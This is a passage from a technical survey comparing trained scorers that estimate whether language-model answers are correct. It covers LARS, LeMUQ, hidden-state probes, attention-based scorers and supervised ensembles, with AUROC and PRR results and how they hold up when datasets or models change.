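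Methods that compare sampled answers lost the most in Turkish, presumably because the model that compares meanings works less well in that language. Eccentricity scored 0.12 lower than in English, while LARS scored 0.04 lower. LARS therefore has a much larger lead over the best sampling methods in Turkish than in English. For a team working in a language without good tools for comparing meanings, this larger lead is a stronger reason to train a scorer than the comparison with TokenSAR.

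RoBERTa was trained on English text, and Yaldiz and colleagues mention no multilingual replacement for these tests. If they used the ordinary version, LARS performed well in Turkish with little prior training in the language. It could have learned useful words and patterns from the 13,000 questions, and names are often the same in both languages. Machine translation probably garbled some questions and reference answers, which would make the evaluation of every method less accurate.

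### How strong the comparison is

The formulas and most of the sampling methods used no labels. The main competing method that did was SAPLMA, and comparing LARS with it is a weak test of whether LARS makes the best use of labels.

On TriviaQA, SAPLMA had an AUROC between 0.658 and 0.785, at least 0.059 below LARS for every model. But it also scored lower than TokenSAR, which uses no labels, for three of the five models. For Llama2-7b its AUROC was 0.741, slightly below the text-only scorer's 0.750. A probe has far more information about the model than a text-only scorer does, so this result suggests that SAPLMA used an unsuitable layer or too simple a network. Stacey and colleagues found large differences between probes in their tests, and a better probe might have come much closer to LARS.

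The results also come from single runs, and two sets of results in the paper suggest how much such numbers can vary. For both sets, Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on TriviaQA and Natural Questions together and tested it on TriviaQA answers from the same chat model. The AUROC for Llama2-7b is 0.841 in the first set and 0.858 in the second. The second set is higher for all four models that appear in both, by 0.012 to 0.025. Chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same set every time, so the amount of training data or some setting probably differed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

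The results for Natural Questions contain a similar discrepancy. When LARS is trained on that dataset alone, its AUROC for Llama3-8b is 0.812 in the main results and 0.794 in an appendix. Both discrepancies are too small to erase a lead of 0.10 over the formulas, but they are as large as many of the differences between versions of LARS and nearly as large as its lead over Eccentricity for Llama3-8b.

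Yaldiz and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score for LARS, so all these gains are gains in ranking.

### Later work with LARS

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), by Bakman, Kang and colleagues including Yaldiz, points out that researchers designed and tested LARS and most similar methods on closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory. Many applications instead give the model a document and ask about its contents. A model can then fail in new ways, for example by ignoring the document and giving an outdated answer from memory. That answer may have high token probabilities because the model learned it well.

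Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), a group at Radboud University that shares no authors with the LARS paper, have since retrained LARS for such a setting. Their paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, uses it as one of several baselines on questions about pictures, which a model answers using text found by a search system. They tested two models that accept images, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023 and the much newer Qwen3-VL-4B, on two question sets.

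LeMUQ extends LARS by adding three more probabilities for every token of the answer. For example, if the question is "Where is this bird commonly found?" and the model answers "Canary Islands", LeMUQ has the model recompute the probabilities of these words without the picture, without the retrieved text, and without either. It then places all four probability tokens after each word and passes the sequence to RoBERTa. If the probabilities hardly change when the picture is missing, the model may not have used the picture to identify the bird.

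LeMUQ averaged an AUROC of 0.88 when the training and test conditions matched, and Binz and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.8 per cent. They show the gains on individual tests relative to the retrained LARS. If the average uses the same baseline, LARS scored about 0.84 or 0.85, close to its original results on TriviaQA. That would be encouraging, because it would mean another group got similar performance from the design on a different task and a newer model.

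Binz and colleagues graded answers by exact match rather than with a language model, so these results can't depend on how GPT-3.5-turbo grades answers. However, exact match is biased against wordy answers, and a trained scorer can learn that bias too, which would raise its AUROC without making it better at recognising false answers.

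## Trained scorers that read hidden states or combine several measures

LARS and LeMUQ score an answer from its words and token probabilities, but a language model computes much more before it produces each token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, passes every token through 32 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model calculates its token probabilities from the last hidden state alone. Several trained scorers use the earlier hidden states, which may contain evidence about an answer's correctness that the probabilities don't. Supervised ensembles instead take only the scores of existing measures as input.

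### Probes on hidden states

SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a small neural network that takes as input the hidden state of one chosen layer at the answer's last token. Because each token's hidden states draw on the tokens before it, this vector can reflect both the question and the whole answer. Like LARS, SAPLMA learns from answers marked right or wrong. Scoring a new answer takes almost no computation and no extra samples.

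A network with thousands of inputs can be of some use even when trained on a few hundred marked answers. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman and colleagues trained SAPLMA on 256 marked answers and tested it on questions about a supplied document. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets: Qasper (scientific papers), HotpotQA (Wikipedia passages) and NarrativeQA (stories). SAPLMA's PRR averaged 0.53 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The best measure without labels, the full SAR method with five sampled answers, averaged 0.49. SAPLMA beat it in only five of the nine combinations, so the gain from using 256 labels was modest and rather unreliable.

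SAPLMA uses only the last token's hidden state, but a longer answer may go wrong well before its last token. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) feed the hidden states of all the answer's tokens into an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. They built the scorer for Capital One, an American bank, where it checks answers that Llama 3.1 8B generates for customer-support staff using the bank's internal documents. Staff rate the answers as they work, and experts then review a sample for correctness, completeness and support in the documents. These reviews supply the training labels.

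The bank's system hides any answer whose score falls below a threshold. It showed 70.1 per cent of the answers, and 95 per cent of those were correct, so out of every 1,000 answers, staff would see about 666 correct ones and 35 wrong ones. How much the scorer contributed depends on how many of the 1,000 were correct before filtering. Outsiders can't check the result because the data are confidential. Huang and colleagues also found that layer 16 worked about as well as layer 32 and gave faster responses, presumably because the scoring run can stop halfway through the model.

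### Attention and predicted entropy

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A model has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. Lookback Lens, a scorer for answers about a supplied document, compares the weights on the document with the weights on the answer so far:

lookback ratio = average weight on document tokens / (average weight on document tokens + average weight on answer tokens)

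One scorer uses the share of attention that each attention head gives to the document. For each head, it divides the average weight on document tokens by the sum of the average weights on document and answer tokens, so weights of 0.03 and 0.01 give a ratio of 0.75. It averages each head's ratio over the answer and feeds all the ratios into a simple classifier trained to predict correctness. The idea is that a model that stops attending to the document is more likely to be making things up. Uncertainty heads are larger scorers that also use attention. Each is a small transformer that takes attention patterns from an unchanged language model and learns to flag false statements.

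The table gives PRR for HotpotQA in the 256-label tests by Bakman and colleagues. It includes their own method, feature gaps.

| Method | Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | none | 0.508 | 0.288 | 0.279 |
| SAR, five samples | none | 0.535 | 0.360 | 0.365 |
| SAPLMA | 256 | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.579 |
| Lookback Lens | 256 | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.600 |
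| Feature gaps | 256 | 0.666 | 0.542 | 0.626 |

Lookback Lens, which uses only attention, did about as well as SAPLMA, which uses only a hidden state. Neither improved on SAR with Llama, but both did far better than SAR with the other two models, whose token probabilities were much less informative. LARS showed a similar pattern, with its largest gains where the formulas did worst. Storing attention weights for the longer documents in Qasper and NarrativeQA exhausted the memory of eight 40 GB GPUs, so Lookback Lens could run only on HotpotQA.

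A semantic entropy probe also takes a hidden state, but it is trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Researchers first compute the semantic entropy of each training question from several sampled answers. They then train a simple classifier to predict from a single answer's hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, and the trained probe needs no further samples.

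The choice of target also limits what the probe can learn. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy is low, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly would assign that answer low uncertainty. A scorer trained on correctness could learn that the model tends to fail on such questions.

A recent comparison is consistent with that limit. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer on correctness labels for 512 questions, using hidden states and statistics from generation. The scorer goes through the model's work step by step and keeps a set of weights over several fixed risk levels. Its final estimate of the risk of error is the weighted average of those levels. For example, levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with final weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give an estimated risk of 0.62. The paper tests the scorer on 1,024 questions in each of three settings,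 two on HotpotQA and one on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning. In all three settings, the scorer had a higher AUROC than the semantic entropy probe, semantic entropy itself and five measures based on token probabilities.

However, none of those baselines was trained on correctness labels. The comparison therefore supports training on such labels but doesn't show that this design is better than SAPLMA, which Shi and colleagues cite as related work but did not test.

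### Three features in place of thousands of numbers

The feature-gap method reduces the hidden states to three numbers before it learns anything about correctness. Its derivation starts from an imaginary ideal model with a next-token distribution P\*, which the actual model's distribution P only approximates. Bakman and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

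−Σ P\* ln P = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

The entropy H(P\*) is the aleatoric part, since even an ideal model would face several acceptable ways to continue. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the actual model falls short of the ideal one and is the epistemic part. Nobody has the ideal model, so they approximate it by the same model under the best possible prompt. Both versions then have the same weights, and the epistemic part has an upper bound:

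KL ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h\* − h‖

W is the matrix that converts the last hidden state into logits, and h\* and h are the last hidden states of the ideal and actual models. If the two hidden states are close, the epistemic uncertainty for that token must therefore be small.

The ideal hidden state is still unknown. Many researchers think that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, so the distance can be broken down into gaps along individual directions. Bakman and colleagues guess that three matter most when a model answers from a document: whether it relies on the document or on memory, whether it has understood the document, and whether it is being honest. They find the directions as follows:

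1. The language model answers each training question normally, and Gemini-2.5-Flash marks the answer.
2. The question, document and answer go through the language model twice more, under opposite instructions. For reliance on the document these are "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge", and for honesty "be honest" and "be a liar". For understanding, one of the two runs has the correct answer added to the document.
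3. Subtracting the hidden states of one run from those of the other leaves one difference per question and layer. Principal component analysis finds the main direction of these differences.
4. The dot product of that direction with the answer's average hidden state gives the strength of the feature. The method keeps the layer where this strength best separates right answers from wrong ones.
5. Training on the marks sets one weight for each feature.

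Scoring a new answer then takes three dot products and a weighted sum. Fitting only three weights makes overfitting much less likely than with SAPLMA, although choosing the layers also uses the labels.

The final score differs greatly from the bound that motivates it. The bound concerns a distance, which can't be negative, whereas the score is a sum whose terms can cancel. To derive the score from the bound, Bakman and colleagues assume that the ideal strength of each feature is a fixed multiple of its actual strength, and the only reason they give is simplicity. The theory therefore suggests which features to look for, but the labels determine whether they are useful.

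Feature gaps averaged a PRR of 0.57 over the nine combinations, compared with 0.53 for SAPLMA. Its average AUROC was 0.733, compared with SAPLMA's 0.721, but it came first in only five of the nine. Its worst result was a PRR of 0.385 for Mistral on NarrativeQA, which was lower than perplexity's. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the length of the stories, because 13 per cent of the samples exceeded Mistral's limit of 32,000 tokens.

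The choice of directions matters. With the same procedure, three random directions gave Llama a PRR of 0.345 on Qasper, compared with 0.649 for the chosen ones. No single feature is reliable. For Llama on NarrativeQA, reliance on the document had a PRR of −0.169, worse than chance. In four of the nine combinations, one feature alone did better than all three together, but not always the same feature, so using all three is the safer choice.

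Fewer labels weaken the method more than Bakman and colleagues suggest. Its average PRR falls from 0.57 with 256 labels to 0.55 with 128 and 0.49 with 64, about the same as SAR, which uses no labels. For Mistral on Qasper, the method scored 0.383 with 64 labels, below perplexity's 0.512, although they write that it remains substantially stronger than its rivals even with 64.

### LARS with retrieved text and pictures

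Binz and colleagues extended LARS into LeMUQ, which also uses token probabilities recomputed without the picture, the retrieved text or both. They trained it on 15,000 questions per dataset, with up to five answers per question. They started both LeMUQ and a retrained LARS from the published LARS weights instead of the ordinary RoBERTa weights.

Without retraining, the published LARS weights reached an average AUROC of 0.73 on the new task, slightly below the 0.75 of entropy over sampled answers. Retraining, which requires labelled data, raised the AUROC of LARS to 0.84. LeMUQ outperformed the retrained version by 0.038 on average, with a larger lead for Qwen3-VL-4B (0.051) than for LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.024).

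The extra probabilities may not explain all of LeMUQ's improvement over LARS. LeMUQ also takes the retrieved text as input, whereas LARS, as Binz and colleagues define it, gets only the question and the answer. They retrained LeMUQ with each of the four sets of probabilities left out in turn, and the average never fell by more than 0.007. Even leaving out the probabilities that the model computed when it wrote the answer lowered the average by only 0.006. Either the four sets largely duplicate one another, or some of the improvement comes from the retrieved text. Testing a version of LARS that also reads the retrieved text would settle the question.

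Much of the gain disappeared when the training data came from elsewhere. The table gives the average AUROC over two models, two datasets and three search systems.

| Training data | LARS | LeMUQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset and same model | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The other dataset, same model | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Same dataset, the other model | 0.78 | 0.76 |

When the dataset changed, the retrained LARS did worse than entropy, and LeMUQ did barely better. LeMUQ averaged 0.83 when the model changed from LLaVA to Qwen but only 0.70 when it changed from Qwen to LLaVA. Binz and colleagues suspect that LeMUQ had learned patterns specific to Qwen's probabilities. Changing the search system did much less harm.

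### Supervised ensembles

An ensemble's inputs are the scores of measures such as LNS, semantic entropy and the model's own judgement of its answer. If these scores are s₁ to s_K, logistic regression, the simplest trained combination, computes

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K)))

Training on marked answers sets the weights and the constant b, using the same loss as for LARS. Suppose an answer has an LNS of 0.80, 40 per cent of the sampled answers agree with it, and the model rates it at 0.90. With weights of 1, 4 and 2 and a constant of −3, q is 0.77. If none of the samples agreed, q would be 0.40. This kind of scorer has one weight per measure instead of the 125 million parameters of LARS, so anyone can see which measures count. A word like "might" affects q only if it changes one of the inputs.

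In the largest test of this idea so far, Chauhan and colleagues used nine datasets and four commercial models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). Five of the datasets have short answers. BigMath and OpenR1-Math contain mathematics problems, HotpotQA (here without its passages) and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and DROP tests reading comprehension. Two more datasets contain programming problems, and in the last two the model writes a paragraph about a river or a mushroom. The main results count the two programming datasets as one, so there are 32 settings (eight datasets times four models).

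They compared logistic regression with a weighted average, random forests and gradient boosting. The last two combine decision trees, which sort answers by a series of thresholds, such as "agreement above 0.6, then own judgement above 0.8". A random forest averages many trees fitted to different samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

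The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single measure in 30 of the 32 settings. In the other two it was slightly lower, at 0.850 against 0.857 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on BigMath and 0.782 against 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA. Reporting the best of four combinations favours the ensembles, but the researchers also picked the best single measure on the test answers, which favours the single measure more.

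The ensemble's lead was moderate, averaging 0.03 over the twenty short-answer settings, with a maximum of 0.066 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on OpenR1-Math. On code the lead was 0.01 or 0.02. The ensembles also beat the fixed formula CoCoA in every setting where both ran, which is some evidence that fitting the weights to the task helps.

Gains appeared with about 100 labelled answers, the smallest number tried in most settings. The weighted average was usually stable by 100 to 200 answers, and logistic regression by 200 to 300. The tree-based methods needed more labels but could score higher. On OpenR1-Math, a random forest reached 0.90 for both Gemini models, while the weighted average for Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed at 0.80. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best all-round choice. They also note that a team needs labelled answers anyway to find its best single measure, and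 can use the same answers to train an ensemble.

If a model answers nearly every question correctly, even a large set of labelled answers can contain few mistakes for a scorer to learn from. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 94 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 labelled answers would include only about six mistakes. A team with an accurate model should probably judge whether it has enough labels by how many wrong answers they include.

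Which measures went into the ensemble mattered more than how it combined them. The table averages AUROC over the twenty short-answer settings.

| Measures available | Best single measure | Best ensemble | Settings where the ensemble led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only, including ten sampled answers | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
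| All measures | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining six measures of the same token probabilities brought almost no improvement. The product, LNS, the minimum and similar measures tend to fail on the same answers, so a classifier gains little by combining them. The probability-only version of LARS likewise hardly improved on LNS. LARS did better when it used words as well as probabilities, and adding samples also improves an ensemble.

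The ensembles that need only text have an average AUROC 0.03 lower than the full ensemble's and no higher than that of the best single measure overall. Chauhan and colleagues call the text-only ensembles "nearly as effective" as the full ones, referring to how often they beat the best single text-only measure. Differences of 0.01 in these results deserve little weight. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only measure has an AUROC of 0.828 and the best of all measures only 0.818, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same answers.

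To test transfer, Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and applied them to its companion, for example from one set of mathematics problems to the other. The transferred ensemble beat the best single measure in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. It was never more than 0.03 below an ensemble trained on the target dataset, and in 13 settings it scored no lower. This looks much better than the transfer of LARS between picture datasets, probably because agreement among samples means much the same thing from one set of facts to another, while the words that signal an error may change. But the test was easy, since the study did not transfer ensembles from mathematics to factual questions or from GPT-4o to Gemini.

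### Combining measures with 100 labels

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) examined how well uncertainty estimation methods work in combination. They used 19 methods, including LARS, SAPLMA, semantic entropy and the model's own judgement, and fitted the combinations on 100 examples.

Different methods produce scores on different scales, so each score s was first normalized to (s − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are that method's average and standard deviation over the 100 examples. For example, a semantic entropy of 2.4 becomes 2 if the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. This step needs the 100 answers but no correctness labels. The alternative was isotonic regression, which does need labels. It replaces each score with an estimated chance of being correct, and its only constraint is that the estimate never falls as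 the method's confidence rises.

The table gives PRR for the main ways of combining the results.

| Combination | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Plain average after normalization | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
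| Linear model after normalization | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Linear model after isotonic regression | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree after isotonic regression | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

On TriviaQA, a plain average of normalized scores matched the best single method for Llama-3-8B and clearly beat it for GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K, the average did worse than the best single method, especially with Llama. Several of the methods compare sampled answers by meaning and work badly on arithmetic, and a plain average counts them as much as the good ones. The linear models, which can give such methods a low weight, matched or beat the best single method in all four cases.

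The single decision tree failed everywhere, but Chauhan and colleagues did well with forests of trees. They suggest that averaging over many trees removes the instability of a single tree, and their forests were also trained on up to 700 examples.

The 100 labels don't include those used to train LARS and SAPLMA. Bakman and colleagues repeated the test without these two, and combining the remaining methods still improved on the best of them. A team with only 100 labeled answers can therefore expect some benefit from combining methods, though perhaps not the results in the table.

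### What access each scorer needs

A team that runs an open model on its own computers can use any of these scorers. A customer of a commercial service gets the text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no hidden states or attention weights.

| Scorer | What it needs from the language model | Extra work for each new answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAPLMA, semantic entropy probe, feature gaps | hidden states | very little |
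| Lookback Lens | attention weights | little computation, much memory |
| LARS | token probabilities | one pass through RoBERTa |
| LeMUQ | token probabilities of the same answer under changed inputs | three more passes through the language model, one through RoBERTa |
| Full ensemble of Chauhan and colleagues | token probabilities and text | ten sampled answers, comparisons between them and a self-judgement |
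| Text-only ensemble | text | much the same |

LeMUQ requires the probabilities of an existing answer under changed inputs. Chat services generally report probabilities only for text they are generating, so in practice LeMUQ is a method for people who run the model themselves.

OpenAI and Google both provide token probabilities for at least some models. The August 2026 study by Chauhan and colleagues used them for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives at each position. All four models were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and their successors may not offer them. OpenAI's API didn't return token probabilities for its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't return them for Claude models in 2025. Support can differ even between models from the same company, so a team should check the documentation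 for the exact model before building a scorer that needs these probabilities.

Token probabilities may be of little use even when a service returns them. On SimpleQA, the best measure based on one answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is barely better than guessing. Gemini-2.5-Pro reasons before it answers, and that reasoning may determine the wording so strongly that right and wrong answers both get high probabilities. Measures based on agreement among samples still worked for Gemini-2.5-Pro, with an AUROC of up to 0.845.

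## What happens when questions, tasks or models change

A trained scorer learns from one model's answers to one collection of questions, but teams usually want to use it on something else. The questions may be new but of the same kind, such as other trivia questions for a scorer trained on TriviaQA. The task may change, for example from recalling facts to arithmetic. A team may also replace the model that writes the answers, or reword the prompt and keep the questions. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift, and they call data that differ from the training data out-of-distribution. Much of the disagreement about trained scorers arises because neither term specifies how large the difference is.

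### LARS on other factual questions

Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, then did the reverse. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models (Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b), with one answer per question.

| Scorer | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed formula for each model | 0.746 | 0.686 |
| LARS trained on TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.748 |
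| LARS trained on Natural Questions | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| LARS trained on both | 0.835 | 0.784 |

LARS's lead over the formulas fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on TriviaQA and from 0.10 to 0.06 on Natural Questions when it was trained on the other dataset. About half of LARS's gain from training therefore seems specific to the dataset, even though both datasets contain short factual questions. Pooling the two training sets reduced performance little or not at all, so a team that expects a mixture of questions can reasonably train on a mixture.

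The smaller lead also affects how LARS compares with sampling. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with the best formula averaged 0.80 across these four models, slightly above the 0.79 of LARS trained on Natural Questions. A team that can generate five extra answers per question would therefore do about as well on TriviaQA without LARS. On Natural Questions, LARS trained on TriviaQA still scored 0.02 higher than semantic entropy.

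Yaldiz and colleagues tested LARS on WebQuestions after training it on the other two datasets. It beat the best formula for all five models and with all four uncertainty methods, by an average of about 0.04 AUROC. With one answer per question, the average lead was 0.06. LARS also beat most of the methods that compare sampled answers, although for Llama2-13b, Eccentricity scored 0.686 and LARS 0.676.

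LARS's AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.73 on WebQuestions, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, which it was trained on. The formulas also did worse on WebQuestions, so the shift away from LARS's training questions can't explain the whole drop. Some WebQuestions items have wrong reference answers, which lowers every method's results. Separating the two causes would require training a LARS model on WebQuestions and comparing it with the transferred one.

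### From trivia to arithmetic

The table gives AUROC on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with one answer per question.

| Scoring function | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b | Mistral-7b | Gemma-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenSAR | 0.579 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.619 | 0.579 |
| LARS trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions | 0.603 | 0.635 | 0.684 | 0.630 | 0.576 |
| LARS trained on GSM8K | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.836 | 0.708 | 0.706 |

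LARS trained on factual questions lost nearly all its advantage. Its average AUROC was 0.626, the same as TokenSAR's, while LARS trained on GSM8K averaged 0.742. For Llama3-8b, the version trained on factual questions scored below all three formulas, including plain LNS at 0.686. For the other four models, its differences from TokenSAR are small for a test of about 1,000 questions.

In Yaldiz and colleagues' results, TokenSAR was ahead of the transferred LARS by 0.001 for Llama2-13b and by 0.003 for Gemma-7b, although they write that LARS still beat the other scoring functions for every model except Llama3-8b. The AUROC of LARS for Gemma-7b is 0.576 in the main results and 0.676 in the appendix. The higher value is probably a misprint, because the PRR is 0.114 in both places and other Gemma-7b results on GSM8K with a PRR near 0.11 have an AUROC below 0.6.

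They attribute the failure to the kind of answer. Training on TriviaQA mostly teaches LARS how far to trust the names of people, places and organisations, which is of little use for judging the numerical answers in GSM8K. The probability tokens may add to the problem, because LARS divides the range of probabilities at quantiles of its training data, and boundaries that suit sentences about people and places may not suit sentences full of digits. Nobody has tested this second explanation. The public trial version of LARS includes GSM8K in its training data, which avoids this failure but doesn't show how well LARS would perform on another unfamiliar task.

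### Answers from a different model

Changing the answering model did less harm. In this test, each LARS learned from one model's answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then scored the answers of all five models. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA with one answer per question.

| Answering model | Best formula | LARS trained on its own answers | LARS trained on another model's answers, average | Lowest of those four |
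| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7b | 0.751 | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.817 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.728 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.805 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.799 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.817 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.747 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.688 | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.783 |

LARS's average lead over the best formula fell from 0.11 to 0.08 on TriviaQA and from 0.11 to 0.07 on Natural Questions. With one answer per question, LARS still beat the formulas in all 40 combinations of training model, answering model and dataset. With sampled answers, it fell behind in three cases, all for Llama3-8b and by no more than 0.004.

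Many of the same questions are probably hard for these models, so a scorer that has learned which topics tend to produce wrong answers can use that knowledge on another of them. The models are also similar in size and age and answered under nearly the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how well a scorer would transfer from one of them to a large reasoning model. The version of LARS that Binz and colleagues retrained lost more performance when it was transferred between two rather different models that accept images.

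LARS can score a new model's answers immediately, as long as the token probabilities are available, whereas a probe that uses hidden states generally has to be retrained for each new model. Hidden-state vectors can differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same position may not represent the same thing.

### How probes fared in ProbeDrift

The LARS tests cover only a few shifts. Stacey and colleagues studied shifts more systematically for probes. They trained over 2,000 probes, using an evaluation framework they call ProbeDrift. Their main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on six datasets. Answers average about two words in TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ (science questions). They are about 38 words long in PubmedQA (medical research questions) and in XSum and CNN/DailyMail, where the model summarises news articles.

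Every probe in the comparison was trained on 1,800 examples, and only the source of those examples varied. The table gives average PRR on the three short-answer datasets for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two probes are versions of SAPLMA that use different layers. HUQ-SATMD measures how far an answer's hidden states are from those of the training examples and combines that distance with the sequence probability.

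| Source of the 1,800 training examples | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | Uncertainty head, one layer | HUQ-SATMD | Sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other question set (medical) | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
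| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset (chats) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The sequence probability has the same PRR in every row because it uses no training data and the test questions stay the same. SAPLMA beat it by 0.06 when trained on the dataset that matched the test questions and trailed it by at least 0.11 otherwise. Across both models and all the shifts, HUQ-SATMD was the only probe-based method to beat the sequence probability on short answers, and it did so only for Llama with training data from nine other datasets, by 0.02. For Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA's PRR fell from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35 when the training data changed, while the sequence probability's was 0.64.

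The performance of untrained formulas also varies between datasets. With Llama, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on CoQA. Perplexity matched it on both but scored only 0.20 on SciQ, where sequence probability scored 0.58. On the longer answers, sequence probability was useless, averaging −0.01. SAPLMA reached 0.32 there when trained on the matching dataset, but no more than 0.12 after any shift.

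The order of the rows is also debatable. Stacey and colleagues arranged the settings from near to far, but SAPLMA did better after training on three summarisation datasets than on one set of medical questions. The medical set is a question-answering dataset like TriviaQA, but its subject and style of answer differ, and three datasets offer more variety than one. As Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, a change of dataset alters topic, length and difficulty together, so "same task" is only a rough guide to how close two datasets are.

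Chance also affected the results, though not enough to explain the pattern. The main results come from one random start. On SciQ, five starts gave averages of 0.62 with SciQ's own training data, 0.51 with nine other datasets and 0.29 with summaries, compared with 0.63, 0.57 and 0.35 from the single start. The main comparison may therefore slightly overstate how well the transferred middle-layer probe performs. More training data didn't reliably help. On three datasets, PRR after training on another task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 when the training set was doubled, but was 0.32 when it was quadrupled.

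To see what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues projected the hidden states onto two dimensions chosen to predict correctness on the training data. Right and wrong TriviaQA answers were partly separate when the training data came from TriviaQA, but almost completely mixed when it came from summarisation. The hidden states still contained information about correctness, because a simple probe trained on either task could predict correctness on that task. But the information lay in a different direction for each task, so a probe trained on one used the wrong direction for the other.

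### Which design choices affect transfer

Several choices that hardly matter on familiar data make a large difference after a shift, most clearly the choice of which layer to probe. Averaged over six models and three datasets, probes with matching training data had a PRR of 0.59 on the middle layer and 0.55 on the last. After training on another task, the PRR fell to 0.20 on the middle layer and 0.05 on the last. The middle layer is a good default but still worth checking, since one model, Qwen-2.5-3B-IT, did best at a layer somewhat past the middle.

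The original SAPLMA uses only the hidden state of the answer's last token, while the version in ProbeDrift averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. Over the same six models, averaging achieved a PRR of 0.59 on familiar data, compared with 0.57 for the last token. When the training data came from another task, averaging achieved 0.20 and the last token 0.08. The last token may contain a lot of information about how answers in a particular dataset end, which averaging would dilute, but Stacey and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Averages that included the question or document did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

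The marks used for training matter as well. As described earlier, probes trained on AlignScore's marks and on a language-model judge's marks did about equally well on familiar short answers. On unfamiliar ones the judge's marks had a slight advantage when AlignScore marked the test (0.56 against 0.52 with training data from nine other datasets) and a larger one when the judge did (0.72 against 0.61). On long answers from PubmedQA, the conclusion about transfer depends on who does the marking:

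| Marks used for both training and testing | Own training data | Nine other datasets | Another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Language-model judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

GPT-5, the judge, may grade the correctness of long answers more accurately, or the probe may have learned patterns in how GPT-5 grades.

Making the network more elaborate did not help. With middle-layer hidden states as input, SAPLMA networks of two to five layers, small transformers and a linear probe trained by gradient descent all performed similarly after a shift. Linear probes fitted by an exact formula did worse. A probe's inputs and training data seem to matter more than its architecture.

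### Falling back on the sequence probability

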